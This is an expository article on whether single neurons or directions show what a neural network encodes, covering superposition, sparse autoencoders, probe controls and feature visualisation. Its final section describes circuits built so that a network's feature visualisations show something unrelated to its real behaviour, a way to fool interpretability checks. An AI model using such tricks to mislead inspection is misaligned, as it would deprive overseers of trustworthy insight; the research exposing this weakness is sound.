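# Do single neurons and single directions show what a neural network encodes?

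## Neurons, directions and the search for what they encode

Single-neuron and single-direction interpretation means explaining a neural network by attaching a concept to one small part of it. The part may be a neuron, such as those researchers have reported for curves, dog heads and the sentiment of a text. It may also be a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons, such as the one that separates "man" from "woman" in some language systems. The practice came from neuroscience, where physiologists had long matched single brain cells to the sights that excite them. Its value in machine learning has been disputed since Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random mixtures of neurons look just as meaningful as single neurons.

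### A layer as a list of numbers

A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or text, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, usually by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is its activation vector for that input, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same filter at every position in the image. All the outputs of one filter form a channel, which counts as one neuron. Many papers use "unit" for either a neuron or a channel.

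A layer of 512 neurons assigns each input a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space. An input's value along a direction is the dot product of the point and the arrow, calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results.

Suppose that input A gives three neurons the activation vector (2, 1, 4). The third neuron, seen as a direction, is (0, 0, 1), so A's value along it is 2×0 + 1×0 + 4×1 = 4, the neuron's own activation. The direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) mixes the first and third neurons, and its length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A's value along v is 2×0.6 + 1×0 + 4×0.8 = 4.4. A second input, B, with the vector (6, 0, 3), scores only 3 on the third neuron but 6×0.6 + 0×0 + 3×0.8 = 6 along v. A therefore ranks above B on the third neuron but below it along v, so a researcher who looks for the highest-scoring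 inputs will find different ones depending on the direction.

Every neuron is therefore a direction, but almost all directions are mixtures of neurons. The layer above has three neurons and infinitely many such mixtures.

### From brain cells to artificial neurons

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of a cat. The cells did not respond to circular spots of light and dark. *The life of the cortical column* reports that, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell began firing rapidly. According to *Wider Than the Sky*, such cells responded best to lines at particular angles. A year later Jerome Lettvin and his associates described five classes of cell in the frog's retina, each responding to its own pattern of light in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses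 of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that he had not believed much of it at first.

Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, later built a general theory from such findings. In 1972 he published a "neuron doctrine" for perception, consisting of five propositions he called dogmas, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. First, the right level for understanding nervous function is the cell. Second, the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. Third, experience and development match the pattern that triggers a neuron to regularities in the stimulation. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Fifth, a high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger is present. The last two assumptions are still common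 in machine learning. Anyone who concludes from a "dog neuron's" high activation that the network is confident a dog is present assumes both.

Resistance to this way of thinking predates the doctrine. In a 1969 lecture, Lettvin himself mocked the idea that complex concepts are located in particular cells by telling students about a fictional surgeon who cut out a patient's memory of his mother cell by cell and then moved on to "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces how the joke became a serious term and cites Hubel, who doubted that any such cell exists but admitted he had no good alternative. David Marr, who founded the computational study of vision, accepted Barlow's point that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but objected that a description of cells leaves out the theory of what they compute and why.

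Later recordings partly supported both sides. Physiologists found "concept cells", which respond to one individual object across very different views of it. But Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) report in their review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, that cells with a clear preference are relatively uncommon, and those with a muddled preference often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially as a group.

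Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described measuring what individual artificial neurons prefer as a practice imported from neuroscience. In its simplest form, a researcher runs a large set of images through the network, sorts them by one neuron's activation, and looks at the top of the list. If the top images all show wheels, the researcher labels the neuron "wheel". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and generated a colour name for every pixel. They then gave each neuron the label of the concept whose marked area best matched the area where the neuron was most active. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons of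 InceptionV1, a vision network. They concluded that the typical neuron is understandable or, where it is not, that some other direction is, but acknowledged that researchers in the field disagreed about this.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and are called polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some subtle visual property and found none; images optimised to excite the neuron contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine one at a time.

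The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered neurons that respond to a single feature rare in large language models, and proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

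Their explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are not all at right angles. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because a concept that is present also produces small values along the directions of absent concepts. There is less interference when concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two of them then seldom occur together. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU can filter out some of the interference.

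Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to compress five artificial concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When every concept was present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

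If the first of the pentagon's five concepts points along the first axis, (1, 0), its two neighbours, 72 degrees away on either side, are roughly (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95), and the other two are roughly (−0.81, 0.59) and (−0.81, −0.59). When only the first concept is present, the value along each neighbour's direction is 0.31, which is the interference. The value along each of the other two directions is −0.81, which a ReLU turns into zero. The first coordinate is positive for three of the five concepts, so someone who inspected it as a "neuron" would find it polysemantic, even though each concept has a definite direction of its own.

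Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their results generalise to large networks. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, only one of which is present at a time, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron switches on for only one concept, the network predicts the next word with certainty in that case and splits its prediction evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for two concepts, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to train networks without superposition, which they had hoped would produce neurons that each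 respond to a single concept.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts lie along directions that are not neurons, and there are more of them than neurons, then the thing to do is to go and look for the directions. Two groups published the same tool for this in 2023: Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network, trained on the activation vectors of the network under study, which stays as it is. It rebuilds each activation vector x from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

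x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of direction dᵢ in x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes these amounts with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so they are never negative and most are zero. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its amounts, is a learned feature. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and studied one of 4,096 most closely.

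With more directions than dimensions, any vector has endlessly many exact recipes, and something has to choose between them. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues the training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and α a number that the researcher sets. The first term punishes poor rebuilding, the second punishes the use of many or large amounts. The pentagon shows what the second term does. The vector (1, 0) equals the first direction taken once. It also equals the sum of the two neighbours taken 1.62 times each. Both recipes are exact, but the amounts add up to 1 in the first and to 3.24 in the second, so the penalty selects the recipe with a single concept in it.

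A transcoder keeps this design and changes the target. Its encoder reads the vector x that enters a layer, and its dictionary must produce the vector y that the layer puts out:

y ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder therefore describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder approximates a step of the network's calculation. Each feature a transcoder learns has an input direction that it responds to and an output direction that it adds to the result.

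Neither formula includes a term for concepts. Training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction. Researchers hope the entries will also mean something to a human reader, but they have to check this afterwards, much as they do with neurons. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a network really consists of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, though they leaned towards the first view because similar features recurred in different networks.

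### Where the meaning is supposed to lie

Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their random mixtures that in the upper layers of a network, the space of activations as a whole, rather than individual neurons, carries the meaning. They pointed to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Such relations still hold after a rotation of the whole space, which changes every coordinate, so no single coordinate is likely to mean anything.

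Bau and colleagues tested this hypothesis by randomly rotating the axes of a layer in a vision network. The rotation should leave as many labelled neurons as before if interpretable concepts lie along most directions, but fewer if training converges on special axes that line up with concepts. They concluded that training does converge on special axes.

Superposition offers a third position. Elhage and colleagues propose that concepts have particular directions, and that two pressures affect whether those directions line up with neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions and encourages concepts to align with them. A shortage of neurons pushes concepts off those axes. Some layers would then have neurons that each encode a single concept and others would have almost none, but the meaningful directions could still be found in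 both.

These situations have different consequences for anyone who relies on a labelled neuron or feature. Bricken and colleagues list what a good set of features would permit, including monitoring a network for a given concept and changing its behaviour predictably. For example, an alarm might be set to go off when a neuron labelled "threats of violence" activates. If the neuron is polysemantic, the alarm will also go off for other texts, such as boxing reports. If the network spreads the concept over many neurons, the alarm will miss some real threats. And if a random direction would have received an equally convincing label, the label may reflect the texts and the person reading them more than the network.

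Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly encourage people to assume that the pictures are typical of what the neuron does, that the neuron does a well-defined part of the network's work, and that the rest of the network behaves like it. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by switching the neuron off relies especially on the second assumption. A neuron said to encode threats may only respond to them, while later layers get their information about threats from somewhere else.

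## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

"Neuron N encodes X" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The response claim is that N's activation is higher when X is present than when it is absent. A researcher refutes it by running the network on a broad sample of inputs with and without X and finding no difference. The information claim is that someone who sees only N's value can tell whether X is present. It fails if no rule for predicting X from that value does better on new inputs than a guess based on how common X is. The use claim is that later layers treat a high value of N as a sign that X is present. Evidence against it comes from changing only N's value and finding that the output does not shift as it would if X had appeared or disappeared.

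An invented network with three neurons keeps these claims apart. It reads messages and makes two decisions, whether to block a message and whether to file it under sport. Let t be 1 if the message contains a threat and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it is about boxing and 0 otherwise. The neurons are

N₁ = ReLU(t + b), N₂ = ReLU(1 − t), N₃ = ReLU(t)

The network blocks a message if N₃ is above ½ and files it under sport if N₁ − N₃ is above ½. No later step uses N₂.

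| Message | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Block? | Sport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Boxing only | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Threat only | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

If the four kinds of message are equally common, N₁ averages 1.5 on threats and 0.5 on other messages, so it responds to threats. But changing N₁ never affects blocking. Raising it from 0 to 1 on a harmless message makes the network file the message under sport, so the network uses N₁ as a sign of boxing. N₂ is 0 for every threat and 1 for everything else, so it carries perfect information about threats without responding to them. A neuron can therefore carry information about X without responding to X. Changing N₂ affects neither decision. Only N₃ satisfies the use claim for threats. N₂ and N₃ detect threats equally well, and observing more messages would never reveal that only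 N₃ affects blocking.

"Encodes" also does not distinguish "N responds whenever X is present" from "N responds only to X". N₁ is active for every threat, but also for boxing. A neuron that is active only for death threats responds only to threats, but it misses others, such as threats of a beating. When a concept is rare, a neuron can respond to nearly every instance of it and still be activated mostly by other things. Suppose that one message in a thousand contains a threat, and that N is active on 99 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of other messages. Among 100,000 messages, N is active on 99 of the 100 threats and 999 of the 99,900 other messages, so only 9 per cent of the messages that activate it are threats.

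"X is encoded in N alone" is a still stronger claim, and nobody can establish it by examining only N. Without N₃, an observer could still detect every threat from N₂, so the information is not in N₃ alone, even though blocking depends on N₃ alone. Now suppose the network instead blocked messages whenever N₃ − N₂ was above −½. It would make the same decisions, but using both neurons. Setting N₃ to zero would not stop it blocking threats, because N₂ would keep the difference above −½, but raising N₃ to 1 on a harmless message would make it block that message. A test of the use claim should therefore both raise and lower the neuron's value.

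### Information a network holds but does not need

Most evidence for information claims comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from activation vectors. A probe can succeed partly by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

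A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored about the same on the real tags (97.3) but much higher on the random ones (92.8). Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which is different from a neuron's selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons widened the gap from 4.5 points to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words were easier to identify from it.

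Later researchers disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the best possible control probe just memorises each word's tag, and the task bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, after its own method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags even though another comparison had suggested that it memorised the least of the probes tested. Activation vectors contain word identity, which makes memorising easier. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but a probe that does nearly as well on random labels is poor evidence that the network learned anything about grammar.

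Researchers still use such controls, adapting them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching an internal state from a written-out chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

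A single neuron with a threshold can memorise very little, but the best of many neurons can still match the labels by chance. If 10,000 neurons each switch on at random for half of all messages, about ten of them (10,000/2¹⁰) will match the labels on a set of ten messages. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would reveal this problem, as would testing the chosen neuron on new messages.

Even a well-controlled probe supports only the information claim. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense (69,652 of the original 392,702), so that tense could not help with the decision, and others on equally many ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses, where guessing would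 score 50 per cent. In one type of network, the probe scored 82.93 per cent after ordinary training and 82.79 after past-tense training. The results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (79.53 and 78.81) and whether the object was (76.11 and 75.48).

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, but was again nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also trained networks to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller layers retained less of this irrelevant information.

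The networks were small by current standards, but one case is enough to establish that a successful probe does not show that a network uses the information. The experiment shows that the networks did not *need* tense, but finding out whether tense affected their outputs would require changing the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early method by Elazar and colleagues, who found the directions a probe relied on, removed them and measured the change in performance. The paper draws the same distinction between information a probe can decode and information the model relies on.

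Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, then compared probes with interventions. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and a separate summary vector, from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the vector of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image containing only that shape changed the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers use the shape vectors from the middle of the network but not those from near the end. They call this explanation preliminary and studied only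 one network and artificial images.

The middle layers show why negative results need careful interpretation. Ravichander and colleagues thought that a probe's failure could be more informative than its success. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail only because the information is in a form it cannot recover. A failed probe therefore counts against an information claim only for the kinds of probe tried.

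Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features learned by a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing sets of these shared features changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed it on 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it on 1 per cent.

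The shared features were bound to have an advantage, since the researchers chose them partly for their expected effect on the answer. It is more informative that features important to the probe had so little effect, though more than random features. The difference between the two sets also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, the shared set changed 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only set changed 8.5 per cent. The study used one model and one main probe, so it is modest evidence about how large the gap between information and use usually is.

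### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science similarly ask when a brain state *represents* something rather than merely varying with it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes representations as information, as usable information and as information the system actually uses. On the information view, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it without further processing, so it would not count as usable. The paper does not rank these views, since each suits different research.

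The information a state carries is not enough to determine what the state represents, for two reasons. First, a state can carry information about several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture. Second, the amount of information does not explain error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, even though their visual system has as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

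Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the network took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the network's activations can misrepresent the word's part of speech.

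Harding tests for information with a probe that succeeds on new inputs. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, the information h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average prediction loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. A high loss guarantees nothing, because a better probe might exist. The test for use changes h so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about Z, leaves h otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the network performs worse.

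It is difficult to remove one kind of information from a network and leave everything else unchanged. To choose "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children … at us", for example, a network may need to represent both which nouns are singular and the sentence's grammatical structure. The same activation vector can carry both, so an intervention meant to remove one may damage the other.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which says that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman argues that accuracy alone explains neither, since someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways can get around with a map that is wrong about everything else. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single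 task, because having a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just along one route.

The maps show that success also depends on how a system uses its representations, but they don't show that we can do without the possibility of error. If a neuron labelled "threats" activates on a boxing report, the activation may be a mistake about threats or a correct response to violent language. To decide which, a researcher has to say what would make the activation wrong. In the invented network, N₁'s activation for boxing is not a mistake, because the network uses N₁ to file messages under sport. Yetman's point about tasks is harder to dismiss. Someone who has tested a neuron on only one task should name that task in the claim or test the neuron on others.

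### Four versions of one hypothesis

A claim can name the right sense of "encode" and still be too vague to test. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen such a claim by writing four versions of a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond more strongly to some feature, such as curves, than to others. The same steps work for a claim about a neuron N in a network that blocks threatening messages.

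| Version | Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis, condensed | The same step for neuron N |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | N is the network's threat neuron. |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. | If N matters for recognising threats, it should respond to them. |
| Average | If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. | If N is necessary for recognising threats, setting it to zero should make the network less accurate. |
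| Strong | Removing neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage. | Setting N to zero should make the network miss at least 20 per cent of the threats it now blocks, especially those that activate N most, and barely affect other messages. If the network relies more on a direction across several neurons, removing that direction should make it miss more. |

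The very weak version is not falsifiable, because nobody has said what it would mean for selective neurons not to be the "foundation", or for N not to be the threat neuron. The weak version makes a prediction that could fail, but it includes no baseline for how many selective neurons to expect by chance. It also does not account for the possibility that such neurons exist without being important. This matters because Leavitt and Morcos cite studies in which networks did not need class selectivity to perform well.

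The average version includes an experiment and a predicted result, but a fall in accuracy would not show that N has anything to do with threats. If N also responds to spam, removing it could make the network worse at blocking spam without changing how it treats threats. The strong version avoids this problem by specifying which messages the network should handle less accurately. It also tests a rival explanation, so researchers can still learn something about the network if the prediction about N fails. The figure of 20 per cent is arbitrary, but choosing it before the experiment stops a researcher from counting any small drop as a success.

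Leavitt and Morcos write that their strong version separates necessity from sufficiency. Yet both its experiments remove something, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that removing single neurons cannot test whether selectivity is sufficient. To test sufficiency, the claim about N could also predict that raising N's value on harmless messages should make the network block more of them. This test would also detect a neuron whose removal has no effect because another neuron backs it up.

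## Reading a neuron from the inputs that excite it most

Most claims that a neuron encodes a concept start with the inputs that excite it most. Researchers can search a dataset for these inputs or construct one that maximises the neuron's activation, a method called feature visualisation. Both methods provide evidence about whether the neuron responds to the concept, and that evidence comes from the neuron's highest activations.

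### Finding top examples and constructing images

To sort a dataset by a neuron's activation, a researcher needs one number for each input. But a channel produces a number for every position in an image, and a neuron in a language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher usually takes the average or the maximum. The average tends to rank texts that excite the neuron moderately throughout above texts with a single spike, and the maximum tends to do the opposite. The researcher then reads the ten or twenty highest-scoring inputs and names what they have in common.

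Feature visualisation starts from random noise, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe in *Feature Visualization*. The researcher calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation a, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η is a small step size. The researcher repeats this step until the activation stops rising much. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used at least 2,500 steps per image.

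The plain procedure tends to produce patterns that excite the network but look meaningless to people. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, note that researchers later put much effort into producing more natural images, for example by penalising fine-grained noise. Researchers also shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. To detect polysemantic neurons, they optimise several images at once and reward differences between them. The final images therefore depend partly on what the researcher decided a good image should look like.

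Top examples are real inputs, but their features occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to feathers will have birds as its top examples, so a viewer can't tell from the photographs whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky. An optimised image should in principle contain only what excites the neuron, but the network would never otherwise receive such an image.

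Both methods leave out the middle of the neuron's range. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 texts out of a million, and a researcher reads the top 20. If its activation averages 10 on those 20 texts and 1 on the other 9,980, the top 20 account for only about 2 per cent of its total activation. The other 98 per cent, which later layers also receive, comes from texts the researcher hasn't read.

### One neuron, different datasets

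The label a researcher gives a neuron can also depend on which dataset they search. As a result, a neuron can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it in fact encodes something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and describe it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Directions that mix several neurons can give the same false impression.

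Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text, and partly to the datasets. Common text datasets cover only narrow slices of the sentences English allows, so a neuron's top examples may look quite different from one dataset to another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have no reason to doubt a label based on its top examples.

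A hypothetical neuron shows how narrow datasets can mislead. Suppose its activation is about 4 for song lyrics, 3 for recipes, 2 for dialogue and 1 for weather reports. Its top examples would all be recipes in a dataset of recipes and weather reports, but all lyrics in a dataset of lyrics and dialogue. Two researchers could each choose a label that fits their own data perfectly, and neither label would describe the neuron. If they merged the datasets and read only the top examples, they would see lyrics and miss the recipes in the middle of the range, so they have to inspect the datasets separately.

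The study covers one fairly old model, and other models may have different geometry. But any dataset can be narrow, so anyone who bases a claim on top examples should at least name the dataset they came from.

### Whether people can predict the neuron's response

If top examples explain a neuron, they should help someone predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and nine from the opposite end of its range. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly excited the channel, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

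| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Optimised images | 82% |
| Photographs from a dataset | 92% |

Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, scoring 92 per cent with photographs means they knew it 84 per cent of the time, and scoring 82 per cent with optimised images means they knew it 64 per cent of the time. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, the gap under the same conditions was wider, with 91 per cent correct for photographs and 72 per cent for optimised images. Only 10 people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, but photographs did better in both.

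Published pictures may come from unusually clear neurons, so the experiments also compared channels chosen for their interpretability with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who knew the technique did no better than people who did not. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and about 65 per cent for optimised images when participants saw only one strongly activating reference image instead of several, and papers often illustrate a neuron with just one picture.

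This was the easiest version of the task, because both test photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with nine vision networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained on more data, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

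They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the test photographs now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very end. Even at the 99th percentile, where an image excites the neuron more than 99 out of 100 images do, accuracy with photographs dropped sharply and accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Neurons that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict at these percentiles.

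The harder task could be unfair if a neuron behaves differently at its highest activations than at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the highest activations formed a separate peak in the distribution, and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They took this to mean that the neuron was doing the same thing at both levels. I don't think this settles the question, because several concepts with overlapping activation ranges can also add up to a smooth curve.

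 The invented neuron for lyrics and recipes would produce such a curve if its activations varied enough within each kind of text.

The task also doesn't require participants to name a concept. They can choose correctly by matching colours or textures, without having any description in mind. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not explain them. A high score therefore shows that the reference images are informative, but not that a researcher's label for them is correct.

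### Optimised images that mislead

An image successfully optimised to excite a neuron can still give the wrong idea of what the neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, but the input that excites it most may be a plain grey square.

One such neuron is easy to write down. Take images with 10,000 pixels, let dᵢ be the difference between pixel i and mid-grey, and choose the units so that these differences have a standard deviation of 1 in the noise images. The neuron computes

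a = ReLU(10,000 − ½(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₀,₀₀₀²))

In a noise image, the squared differences average 1, so their sum is about 10,000 and the activation is about 5,000. In an ordinary photograph with more contrast, the squared differences might average 9, and the activation is zero because 10,000 − 45,000 is negative. In a dataset of photographs and noise images, the top examples will therefore all be noise. But the activation is highest, at 10,000, when every difference is zero and the image is a grey square. Optimisation correctly finds this maximum, but the resulting image doesn't show that noise activates the neuron about half as strongly.

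Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Don't trust your eyes*. For neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, cannot guarantee a smaller worst-case error in predicting its other values than always guessing the midpoint. Two functions of a single pixel's brightness x, x itself and x¹⁰, illustrate why. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second about 0.11. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but optimised images can still be informative in practice, as the 82 per cent in the prediction experiment shows.

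Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. They started with two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced during optimisation. Such images start as noise, so they are easy to recognise. With a large constant k, the added circuit computes

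B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

With k = 100 and some made-up activations, it works like this:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image during optimisation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, A copies the feather neuron. During optimisation, the only way to increase A is to increase D, so the finished image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used the same circuit to swap the visualisations of the whole last layer, and a variant of it to make neurons' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Altering every visualisation in the layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

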